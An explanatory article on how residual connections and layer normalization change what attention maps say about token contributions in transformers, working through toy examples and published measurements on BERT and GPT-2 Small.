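# Residual connections and layer normalization in attention-based attribution

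## What does an attention layer add to a token's vector?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors, and the model uses the final ones to make a prediction. In the attention step, information moves from one token's vector to another's. Units called attention heads do this by computing weights over the tokens they can draw on, which researchers often plot as a grid called an attention map. Attention-based attribution uses these maps, or refinements of them, to estimate how much each input token contributed to what the model computed.

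An attention weight alone does not measure how much one token contributes to another's vector. A residual connection adds the head's output to the vector the token already has, and layer normalization rescales the result before the next component uses it. According to *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, virtually all transformer language models use layer normalization, and its nonlinearity makes them harder to interpret.

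### One token through GPT-2 Small

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that predicts the next token of a text. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of its four versions, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Each layer has 12 heads, so each head works internally with 768 / 12 = 64 dimensions.

Take the token at position i of a prompt. The model first adds two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Their sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that position, to which every later component adds its output. Each of the 12 layers (or blocks) then does the following:

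1. Layer normalization makes a rescaled copy of the stream vector. The stream vector itself stays as it was.
2. Each of the 12 heads averages transformed versions of the rescaled copies at position i and at all earlier positions, and produces a vector of 768 numbers.
3. The block adds these 12 vectors to the stream, together with a constant vector (a bias).
4. A second layer normalization makes a rescaled copy of the updated stream. The MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time, turns the copy into one more vector of 768 numbers, and the block adds that as well.

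In symbols, with aᵢʰ for the output of head h, bₒ for the constant and LN for layer normalization (each use has its own learned numbers):

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ aᵢʰ + bₒ

x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(LN(x′ᵢ))

After the twelfth block, a final layer normalization rescales the stream. The unembedding matrix has one direction for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. It turns the rescaled stream into logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token.

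This procedure only adds to the stream, so the stream's final value at a position is the sum of two embedding vectors, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and 12 constants. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their method for decomposing transformers on this additive structure. They describe components as reading from the stream and writing to it, and a component's write is the vector it adds. A later component can remove an earlier one's write only by adding its negative.

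### A head's write as a sum over source tokens

An attention head uses two separate calculations to determine what it adds to a token's vector. One produces the attention weights. The head computes a query of 64 numbers from the rescaled vector at position i, and a key of 64 numbers from the rescaled vector at each source position j. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides the result by √64 = 8. A softmax over the scores for all permitted positions then turns them into weights αᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

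The other calculation settles what the head moves. A value matrix Wᵥ compresses the source vector from 768 numbers to 64, and an output matrix Wₒ expands it to 768 again. Both steps are linear apart from a constant, so it makes no difference whether the head averages first and expands afterwards or the other way round. With uⱼ = LN(xⱼ) for the rescaled source vector, a single head's write is

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(uⱼ), where f(u) = (u Wᵥ + bᵥ) Wₒ

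The function f is the value-output map, which is the same for every token and every text, while the weights α change with each prompt. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is entirely separable from what information it takes from them. Everything a head writes first passes through 64 numbers, so its output can vary in at most 64 independent directions of the 768-dimensional stream.

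Transformer implementations usually hide this sum by concatenating the 12 heads' 64-number results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, so the multiplication becomes a sum of 12 separate products. The decomposition is exact, so an analyst can describe what one head adds to the token's vector without approximation.

The attention weights add up to 1, so the constant bᵥWₒ is added to the write in full whatever the attention pattern. An analyst can divide this constant among the source tokens in proportion to their weights, as the formula above does, or count it separately. The choice changes the lengths credited to individual tokens but not the write itself.

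### What the attention weight leaves out

An attention weight is one factor in one term of this sum. It omits the size of the transformed source vector f(uⱼ), the vector already in the residual stream, and the rescaling that follows.

A toy case with four dimensions instead of 768 makes the first omission concrete. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to source token A and 0.2 to source token B, and the value-output map turns A into (1, 0, 0, 0) and B into (0, 10, 0, 0). The head writes

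0.8 · (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 10, 0, 0) = (0.8, 2, 0, 0)

A's attention weight is four times B's, but B's part of the vector added to the residual stream is two and a half times as long as A's.

Something like this happens in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing the weight α with the length of the weighted vector, ‖α f(x)‖, and compared the two in BERT-base. BERT is a Google model that fills in masked words, and its base version also has 12 layers of 12 heads. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the length of f(x) within a head typically varied by about 22% around its average, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

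The transformed vectors of some tokens tended to be shorter when the attention weight was larger. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on [SEP], a marker that separates passages and has no content of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between this token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], the marker at the start of the input, and −0.25 for commas and full stops. Measured by ‖α f(x)‖, the contributions of all these tokens were generally small. This fits an older conjecture that a head puts its weight on a separator when there is no useful information to retrieve, although a correlation alone can't show that the heads learned to do so for that reason.

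For all other tokens, the correlation between weight and length was −0.06, close to zero, so the pattern of high weight on short vectors is limited to markers and punctuation. Frequent words had shorter transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. Frequency rank and attention weight were practically unrelated (0.06).

These results describe lengths inside BERT, and they don't establish that length is a better guide than attention weight to what a token contributes. In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues compared both measures with reference word alignments. They trained German-to-English translation models and, for each English word, picked the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with lengths; averaged over all layers,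 it was 68.5 and 60.4. Lengths did moderately better, but the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice between weight and length.

Scoring sources by the length ‖α f(x)‖ ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them up, but both sources still get full credit.

The attention map also leaves out the vector that the token had before the attention layer ran. In the toy case, let that vector be (7.2, 0, 0, −6), which has a length of about 9.4. The head adds a vector with a length of about 2.2, and the result is (8, 2, 0, −6), which is still mostly the original vector. The attention map would look the same if the added vector were a hundred times larger or smaller, because the weights add up to 1 in every case. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues,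 2021) measures contributions by vector length and reports that other tokens account on average for less than a fifth of the updated vector in BERT-base.

### Layer normalization in four steps

The third omission takes more algebra. For a vector y with d entries, layer normalization computes

LN(y) = γ ⊙ (y − m(y)) / σ(y) + β

Here m(y) is the average of the d entries, σ(y) is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the variance under the square root, so that they never divide by zero.) The formula contains four steps:

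- **Centre:** subtract the average m(y) from every entry.
- **Divide:** divide every entry by the scale σ(y).
- **Gain:** multiply each entry by its own learned number from γ.
- **Shift:** add the learned vector β.

Apart from the division by σ, layer normalization is an affine map, a linear map plus a constant, as Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) note for GPT-2 in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. Centring is a fixed linear map that removes the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The gain is also a fixed linear map, and the shift is a constant. But σ depends on all 768 entries of the vector and changes with every token and every text. After centring and division, a vector always has length √d, about 27.7 in GPT-2 Small, whatever its original length.

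At first sight this rules out any division of credit. If y is a sum of parts, then σ(y) is not the sum of the parts' own standard deviations, and normalizing each part separately gives the wrong answer. Kobayashi and colleagues showed in their 2021 paper that an exact split exists all the same. Write y = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

y − m(y) = Σₚ (yₚ − m(yₚ))

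Dividing both sides by the single number σ(y), multiplying by γ and adding β gives

LN(y) = Σₚ [γ ⊙ (yₚ − m(yₚ)) / σ(y)] + β

Layer normalization centres each part and applies the gain to it separately, but it divides all parts by the same number, the scale of the whole sum. The shift β doesn't belong to any part, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out when they compare contributions.

The toy numbers confirm it. The updated stream (8, 2, 0, −6) has an average of 1, so centring gives (7, 1, −1, −7). The squares add up to 100, their average is 25, and the scale is therefore 5. With a gain of 1 and a shift of 0 the output is (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4). The three parts of the sum, each centred separately and then divided by the same 5, come out as follows:

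| Part | Before | Centred | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's own vector | (7.2, 0, 0, −6) | (6.9, −0.3, −0.3, −6.3) | (1.38, −0.06, −0.06, −1.26) |
| From source A | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | (0.12, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04) |
| From source B | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (−0.10, 0.30, −0.10, −0.10) |
| Sum | (8, 2, 0, −6) | (7, 1, −1, −7) | (1.40, 0.20, −0.20, −1.40) |

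If each part had gone through its own layer normalization, all three would have had the same length, √4 = 2.

The identity is exact for the run in which the analyst recorded σ, but the parts still depend on one another. If the token's own vector had been larger, making the scale 10 instead of 5, the same write from B would have been half as large after normalization. Without B's part, the scale would not have been exactly 5, so the other two parts would have been slightly different.

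### Where the normalization sits

Models differ in where they apply this operation, and the difference decides what a contribution after normalization can mean. In a pre-norm model each attention layer and MLP gets a normalized copy of its input. In a post-norm model the normalization acts on the sum after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out the two orders side by side:

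```
Pre-norm (GPT-2)
x  → normalize → attention → add x  → x′
x′ → normalize → MLP       → add x′ → next block

Post-norm (BERT)
x  → attention → add x  → normalize → x′
x′ → MLP       → add x′ → normalize → next block
```

Pre-norm is preferred because it makes training easier. Xiong and colleagues showed that the post-norm order produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so engineers have to begin with a very small learning rate and raise it slowly. Pre-norm models can do without this. Their introduction mistakenly cites GPT-2 among the post-norm models. Radford and colleagues state that in GPT-2 they moved layer normalization to the input of each sub-block and added one more at the end. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), which measured models of both kinds, also classes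 GPT-2 as pre-norm.

In BERT, the division acts on the running vector itself. The head's write and the token's old vector are normalized together immediately after they are added, and all later components use the result, so the shared-divisor identity gives one set of contributions for each attention layer. In GPT-2, the write stays in the stream at its original size, and each later component divides its own copy by the stream's scale at that point. GPT-2 Small has 25 layer normalizations, two in each block and one at the end. A write from the first attention layer is normalized separately by 24 of them, each with its own σ and gain, and a write from the last attention layer by two. The identity holds at each normalization, but the divisor differs, so a GPT-2 head's contribution after normalization depends on which normalization the analyst chooses. Direct logit attribution, for example,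 uses the last one, just before the unembedding.

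## How much of a token's updated vector comes from other tokens?

In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of a token's new vector in BERT comes from other tokens and how much from its previous vector. They treated attention, the residual connection and the layer normalization that follows as one unit, the attention block, and left the MLP for later work.

### Splitting the vector in two

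Let xᵢ be the vector of token i when it enters the block. The heads together write Σⱼ Σₕ αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ), where j runs over every token in the text, including i itself and the tokens after it. (BERT's heads read in both directions, unlike GPT-2's.) The residual connection adds xᵢ, which gives a total yᵢ. Since layer normalization divides all parts of a sum by the same scale, its output splits exactly into two vectors plus some learned bias terms:

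cᵢ = N( Σⱼ≠ᵢ Σₕ αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ) )

sᵢ = N( xᵢ + Σₕ αᵢᵢʰ fʰ(xᵢ) )

LN(yᵢ) = cᵢ + sᵢ + bias terms

Here N(v) = γ ⊙ (v − m(v)) / σ(yᵢ), which normalizes each part using the scale of the whole sum yᵢ. The context part cᵢ contains everything the heads add from other tokens. The own part sᵢ comes from the residual connection and from the heads' attention to the token's own position. Neither part includes the bias terms.

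The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

rᵢ = ‖cᵢ‖ / (‖cᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖)

The ratio is 0 when nothing comes from other tokens and 0.5 when the context part and the token's own part are equally long. The analyst adds the vectors from all other tokens, then measures the length of the sum. If one token contributes (0, 5) and another (0, −3), the context part is (0, 2), so the ratio is calculated with a length of 2 rather than the 8 that adding their separate lengths would give.

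### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a token has the vector (8, 0) and its heads give 20% of their attention to the token itself and 80% to other tokens. Attention to itself adds (0.5, 0) to the vector, and attention to the other tokens adds a total of (0, 2).

Judged by attention weights, the mixing is 80%. The lengths of the two writes happen to give the same answer, 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80%. Both calculations leave out the vector that was there before. With the residual connection, the own part is (8, 0) + (0.5, 0) = (8.5, 0), and the ratio drops to

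2 / (2 + 8.5) = 19%

Layer normalization doesn't change this figure if the gain is 1. It divides both parts by the same scale, and in this example centring also shortens both by the same factor.

### The equal-split assumption

Researchers knew before 2021 that attention maps leave out the residual connection, and one popular repair was to give it a fixed weight. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, wrote the update of all token vectors at once as V + AV = (A + I)V. A is the matrix of attention weights, which they averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which passes each token's vector on unchanged. Every row of A adds up to 1 and so does every row of I, so they halved the sum to get back to a total of 1:

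0.5A + 0.5I

In the example, the token's row of A assigns 0.2 to the token itself and 0.8 to the others. After the correction, these weights become 0.6 and 0.4, so the mixing is 40%. Under this formula, the mixing cannot exceed 50%, whatever the attention weights are.

The derivation treats attention as an average of the token vectors themselves. It leaves out the value-output map, which determines the length of the vector that attention adds, so it in effect assumes that this vector and the old one are about the same length. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions. They aimed to rank input tokens by multiplying such matrices across layers, and did not measure how large the residual part is in any one layer. The formula is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to an image model, and *Cognitive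 Alignment At No Cost* (2026) adds the identity and renormalizes the rows in the same way.

### What the measurements showed

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for 32 masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. The models included BERT with 2 to 24 layers, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a similar model trained without BERT's next-sentence task. They ran the models on the 992 Wikipedia passages from their earlier study and roughly a thousand samples each of film reviews, sentence pairs from ten genres, and news.

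They calculated the mixing in five ways for every token in every attention block. The table gives the averages on Wikipedia, next to the values for the example above.

| What the calculation includes | Example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 80% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the attention writes | 80% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and an equal residual | 40% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
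| Lengths and the measured residual | 19% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, measured residual and normalization | 19% | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Nearly all of the drop comes from the residual connection. Including it lowers the figure for BERT-base from 85.2% to 22.3%, and including normalization lowers it by another 3.5 points. The equal-split figure of 48.6% adds no information about BERT because it is half of 97.1%.

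For individual tokens in BERT-base, the full ratio ranged widely, from 1.3% to 61.3%, so in some cases the context part was the longer one. The average was much more stable, staying between 18.3% and 18.8% on all four kinds of text. The 25 retrained copies averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between copies, so an unusual training run can't explain the result.

Model size made more of a difference. The ratio was 37% in BERT-tiny, which has 2 layers, and 15% in BERT-large, which has 24. These two also differ in vector size and number of heads. BERT-small and BERT-medium allow a cleaner comparison, because both have 8 heads and vectors of 512 numbers. The ratio was 27% in BERT-small, which has 4 layers, and 19% in BERT-medium, which has 8. Deeper models seem to mix less in each layer, perhaps because they have more layers to do it in.

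Within a model, the mixing ratio tended to fall from early to late layers. Its rank correlation with depth was −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base.

The clearest exception was [MASK], the marker that stands in for a hidden word. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, its ratio was 19–30%, against 15–20% for tokens overall. This fits BERT's training task. At most positions the input already contains the correct word and BERT only has to reproduce it, so keeping the old vector works well. At a [MASK] position, BERT has to predict the word from the rest of the text. The ratio for masked tokens was also relatively high in the other models and on the other texts.

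A second pattern, that frequent words had higher mixing ratios than rare ones, was less consistent across models. In BERT-base, the rank correlation between frequency rank (where 1 is the most common word) and mixing ratio was −0.54, which Kobayashi and colleagues interpreted as BERT discounting uninformative words. The correlation was stronger in BERT-large, but it disappeared in BERT-medium and was reversed in BERT-mini (0.42).

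### Why is the context part so short?

If the vector that attention adds were as long as the old vector, the ratio would be around 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues propose three reasons why it is much lower.

The value-output map may shrink its input. To estimate by how much, they merged the maps of all heads in a layer into a single matrix, which is only valid if every head uses the same attention weights. They then considered a random input whose d entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Such a vector has a typical length of √d. After the map its typical length is √(s₁² + … + s_d²), where s₁ to s_d are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along d perpendicular directions. The expansion rate is therefore

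√( (s₁² + … + s_d²) / d )

Averaged over layers, this was 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, so the map shrinks random vectors in both models. In BERT-tiny it was 1.86, which is consistent with that model's higher ratio.

A factor of 0.88 is much too large to explain the measured figure. A write 0.88 times as long as the old vector would give a ratio of 0.88 / 1.88, or 47%. A ratio of 22% requires the context part to be less than a third as long as the own part. RoBERTa-base fits this explanation even less well. Its expansion rate averaged 1.30 and was above 1 in every layer, yet it mixed less than BERT-base. Real token vectors are not random, so the map may shrink them more than the estimate implies, but the estimate doesn't measure this.

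Another proposed cause is that high attention weights on markers and punctuation tend to fall on short transformed vectors, as the group found in 2020. It is unclear how many points of the ratio this accounts for.

Averaging probably contributes too. A weighted average of vectors that point in different directions tends to be shorter than the vectors. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have length 2, but their average, (1, 1), has length 1.4. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, found that the transformed vectors point in much more varied directions than the block's output vectors do, and that in the first layers the directions are almost evenly spread. Such vectors partly cancel when a head averages them. Averaging can't be the full explanation either, since BERT also mixes most in the early layers.

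The last proposed cause is the gain of layer normalization. Dividing by the scale σ shrinks or enlarges both parts equally and doesn't change the ratio, so the fall from 22.3% to 18.8% in BERT-base must come from centring or from the gain. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute it to the gain. If the gain in the two-dimensional example is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.8 for the second, and we ignore centring, the context part shrinks from 2 to 1.6 while the own part stays at 8.5. The ratio then falls from 19% to 16%. In RoBERTa-large, normalization lowered the average ratio much less, from 19.8% to 19.7%.

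There is also some evidence that BERT reverses part of this effect within the same layer. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, found that the second normalization, which follows the MLP, tends to counteract the first in the coordinates where the gains are extreme. They scored input tokens in a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews and compared the scores with a gradient-based measure of importance. With the measured residual, the rank correlation was 0.73. Adding only the first normalization reduced it to −0.21, while adding both raised it to 0.77. Agreement with gradients doesn't prove that a score is right, but a swing this large is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the last 3.5 points.

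### Is the ratio a share of the vector?

It is tempting to read 18.8% as "18.8% of the vector comes from context". That would be correct only if lengths added up, and they do so only for vectors that point in the same direction. Keep the own part at (8.5, 0) and turn the context part, always with a length of 2:

| Context part | Sum | Length of the sum | Context-mixing ratio | Share by dot product |
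|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (10.5, 0) | 10.5 | 19% | 19% |
| (0, 2) | (8.5, 2) | 8.7 | 19% | 5% |
| (−2, 0) | (6.5, 0) | 6.5 | 19% | −31% |

The ratio is the same in all three rows, although the context lengthens the vector in the first row, mostly rotates it in the second and shortens it in the third.

The last column uses a measure from Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. They take the dot product of a part p with the whole vector e and divide it by the squared length of e:

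share(p) = p · e / ‖e‖²

These shares always add up to 1, because the dot products of the parts with e add up to e · e. But a share can be negative or greater than 1, as in the last row, where the token's own part has a share of 131%.

Mickus and colleagues used the measure to split BERT-base's vectors at each layer into the accumulated contributions of the input embedding, the attention layers, the MLPs and the biases. The attention term never averaged above 0.3 at any layer, while the MLP term was at least 0.4 in most of them. These results show that the modest size of attention's contribution is not just a by-product of comparing lengths. They can't be used to check the 18.8%, however, because their attention term includes attention to the token itself and accumulates over layers.

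A term's size is also a poor guide to how much the model uses it. When Mickus and colleagues gave BERT's own output layer only the attention term, it recovered the right word 39.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the complete vector. With only the MLP term, which was larger, it recovered 1.4%. With a newly trained output layer, the results for the two terms were much closer, at 49% and 54%, so the gap depends heavily on which output layer is used.

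Ferrando and colleagues raise another problem with lengths. A few coordinates of transformer vectors have unusually large values, and because calculating a length involves squaring every coordinate, those few can dominate the result. The researchers tried replacing length with the distance between a token's contribution and the block's output, which takes direction into account. They compared the two methods by deleting the tokens each ranked highest and recording how far the predicted probability fell. For BERT on film reviews, the average drop was 0.30 with distances and 0.13 with lengths. This suggests that length misses something the model relies on, although the experiment tested the ranking of tokens and not the overall level of mixing.

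### The token's own vector already contains context

The most important objection is that the ratio counts the whole vector arriving through the residual connection as the token's own. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that from the second layer on, this vector is the output of earlier layers, so it already contains information from other tokens.

[MASK] has the same word embedding everywhere in BERT's input, so any information its vector later carries about the hidden word, other than its position, must come from other tokens. Yet the average ratio for [MASK] in the middle and later layers is at most about 30%. The ratio can therefore be low in every layer even when the final vector depends almost entirely on context. As a very rough illustration, if the ratio were a true share, twelve layers that each kept 81% of the incoming vector would leave 0.81¹² ≈ 8% of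 the original.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also tests the measure on sentences where a single word decides the answer, such as a plural subject that calls for "do" instead of "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must have used that word. Yet the length-based measure, with the residual and normalization included, gave the deciding word a very low score. This is partly because the scores for each sentence had to add up to 1, so a measure that assigns most of the total to the [MASK] position itself has little left for any other word.

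A comparison across layers is less vulnerable to that problem. The experimenters trained classifiers to read singular or plural from the [MASK] vector at each layer, and checked whether the classifiers did better at layers where a measure gave the deciding word more credit. The rank correlation was 0.52 for the lengths of the attention writes alone, −0.35 with the residual added, and 0.12 with normalization added as well. The paper's own method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vectors to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the layer's output changes. Its correlation was 0.65. Adding the residual therefore made a length-based score worse at identifying which other tokens matter at a given layer. This doesn't make the 2021 measurement wrong, because that ratio measures how far a single attention block moves the vector it receives.

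The MLP, the other half of the layer, can also change how much each token contributes. Its input is already a mixture of tokens, and a nonlinear function can strengthen one token's part of that mixture and weaken another's. In their 2023 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the analysis to the MLP and compared the maps of token contributions before and after it. In BERT-base, the average change, measured as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps, was 0.21. They also found that the residual connection and normalization around the MLP tend to cancel part of its effect.

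## Does a token's own vector also dominate in GPT-2 Small, and does that make heads unimportant?

The context-mixing ratios of under 20% come from post-norm models such as BERT-base. In GPT-2, layer normalization rescales only the copy of the residual stream that each component takes as input. A disturbance at one layer therefore carries through to the output by addition, as *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) points out for a small GPT-2.

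This changes the two parts that the ratio compares. With uⱼ = LN(xⱼ) for the normalized copy at position j, and without the constants, they are

cᵢ = Σⱼ<ᵢ Σₕ αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(uⱼ)

sᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ αᵢᵢʰ fʰ(uᵢ)

The heads transform the normalized copies u, but the residual connection passes on the raw vector xᵢ. Layer normalization gives practically the same result for a vector and for ten times that vector, so the length of xᵢ barely changes what the heads add at position i, but it has a large effect on the ratio. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the token's vector is (8, 0), the heads add (0.5, 0) from the token itself and (0, 2) from other tokens, and the ratio is 19%. If the token's vector were (80, 0), the heads would add the same vectors, and the ratio would be 2 / (2 + 80.5) = 2.4%.

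Whether a token's own vector dominates at a given layer of GPT-2 Small therefore depends on the length of the residual stream vector at that layer relative to the length of the heads' output.

### How fast the stream grows

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured stream lengths in a range of models. In GPT-2 Small, the average standard deviation of the stream vector rises from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last. A centred vector's length is its standard deviation times √768, so the length grows from roughly 55 to 440. It grows by an average of 21% per layer, and the rate increases with depth. GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 48 layers and grows more steadily. Its stream gets about 4.5% longer per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost a fivefold increase in total. These averages exclude the first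 position of each prompt, where the vector is far longer.

Part of the growth comes from the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the value-output matrices get larger from layer to layer at about the same rate as the attention writes. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random normalized vectors into the MLPs, the MLP outputs in layers 30 to 43 grew at the same rate as with real inputs. The match is incomplete, because random vectors produced attention writes about five times as long as the real ones.

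Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation, which they present as a guess, is that pre-norm models have difficulty erasing old content. To remove a vector v from the stream, a component has to write exactly −v, but it receives only a normalized copy of the stream and would have to infer the scale. Writing new content slightly larger than the old is easier, and the old content then makes up a smaller share of the stream. This doesn't explain why the stream vector gets shorter in the later layers of some models from the research group EleutherAI, a result that surprised Heimersheim and Turner.

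According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), the stream also grows in newer pre-norm models, often by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the last layers, far more than in GPT-2 Small. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) compared pre-norm and post-norm in models that gain blocks during training. The typical size of a vector entry reached 11.5 for ordinary tokens and 425 for document-boundary tokens under pre-norm, but stayed below 2.5 for both under post-norm.

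The longer the residual stream vector is, the harder it is for a late layer to change it. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes this as a mismatch of scale, in which each block receives a normalized input but has to update an ever larger vector, which dilutes the contributions of deeper blocks. Normalizing the embeddings, a simple attempted fix, raised the stream's starting length from about 2 to about 45 and flattened its growth in the early layers, but it worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4.

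### Attention writes compared with the stream

There seems to be no published context-mixing ratio for GPT-2 Small. Oh and Schuler (2022) came close to calculating one in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*. They applied the 2021 decomposition to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using the layer normalization in front of the MLP, and split the residual vector equally among the 12 heads. But they wanted to predict word reading times, so they rescaled the vector lengths to add up to 1, like attention weights, and did not compare the token's own part with the rest.

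The growth of the stream sets a lower limit on how much a layer writes. By the triangle inequality, a layer that makes the stream longer by a factor g must satisfy

(‖attention write‖ + ‖MLP write‖) / ‖x‖ ≥ g − 1

The stream grows by an average of 21% per layer in GPT-2 Small, so the sum of the attention and MLP writes must be at least 21% as long as the stream. The sum is that short only if it points exactly along the stream. If it is perpendicular to the stream, it must be √(1.21² − 1) = 68% as long. A typical layer therefore changes the stream substantially, although this calculation can't separate attention's contribution from the MLP's.

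In GPT-2 XL, the MLPs account for more of the change in the residual stream than attention does. Heimersheim and Turner's charts show the stream's length growing from about 30 to over 200, while the length of the MLP outputs grows from about 10 to 100. The attention outputs are shorter, and from about layer 30 they grow more slowly than the stream as a whole.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Using ten school mathematics problems, they divided the length of each write by the length of the stream it was added to. The ratio was fairly stable in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was especially marked for attention.

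They also measured the angle between the writes and the stream. In much of the first half, the writes tended to point against the stream, which suggests that they remove content, while in the second half they tended to point along it. A ratio of lengths would not distinguish these two cases.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) likewise found that most middle layers of language models turn the stream vector only a little. It also found that the vector's length changed mainly in the first and last layers, whereas in GPT-2 it grows continuously.

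These results make it likely that the token's existing vector is also the longer part after most attention layers of GPT-2 Small. How much longer is unknown, and because the stream's length changes eightfold, a single average for all layers would not be very informative.

### How the contribution maps change inside GPT-2

Kobayashi and colleagues included GPT-2 Small, identified by its parameter count of 117 million, in their 2023 study of MLPs. As with BERT, they measured the change a component makes as 1 minus the rank correlation between the contribution maps before and after it. An MLP is nonlinear, so simple algebra can't split its output into one part per token. They therefore used integrated gradients, which adds up the function's slopes on the way from a zero input to the real one and yields parts with exactly the right sum.

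| Average change in the map | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| From the MLP | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| From layer normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Layer normalization thus reorders the contributions in GPT-2 more than the MLP does, and more than layer normalization does in BERT. Some of this difference may arise because the correlation is computed over the whole map at once. Dividing by the scale shrinks all contributions at one position equally, so it can't change their order. But positions differ in scale, so the division moves all the entries for one position up or down relative to those for another. The correlation of 0.38 may therefore partly reflect shifts between positions that leave the order within each position unchanged.

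Kobayashi and colleagues note two differences between GPT-2 and BERT, whose causes they leave to future work. The residual connection around the MLP has a different effect in the two models, and the MLPs change the map most in the early layers of GPT-2, whereas in BERT the layers with the largest changes include late ones. In most layers of both models, the vector that bypasses the MLP is more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding it back largely restores the earlier map. The residual connection cancels less of the MLP's change in the early layers of GPT-2, as one might expect where the residual vectors are still short.

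They also found that the MLP's effect on the map depends on very few coordinates. When they ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gain in the next layer normalization, about 8 of 768, the average change from the MLP fell from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT. Most of the change in GPT-2 therefore came from coordinates that the next layer normalization scales down. Much of a vector's length can come from such coordinates, which is a first reason not to equate length with influence.

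### Why a short write can decide a prediction

A component reads the residual stream by taking dot products with particular directions, so a vector perpendicular to those directions contributes nothing, however long it is. In the two-dimensional example, the token's own part is (8.5, 0) and the context part is (0, 2). A component that reads only the second coordinate receives nothing from the token's own part, even though that part is more than four times as long as the context part.

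The same thing can happen when the model chooses between two output tokens. Suppose token A has the unembedding direction (3, 1) and token B has (3, −1). Before the division by the scale, the dot products are:

| | Token A | Token B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own part (8.5, 0) | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Context part (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Sum (8.5, 2) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 4 |

The own part supplies more than 90% of token A's score, but it raises both tokens' scores by the same amount. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, which here comes entirely from the context part.

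The length of the own part still matters because layer normalization divides the vector by its scale. If we ignore centring, the scale of (8.5, 2) is √((8.5² + 2²) / 2) = 6.2, so the final logit difference is 4 / 6.2 = 0.65. With an own part of (80.5, 0), the scale would be 57 and the difference only 0.07. The longer vector would make the prediction much less certain without favouring either token.

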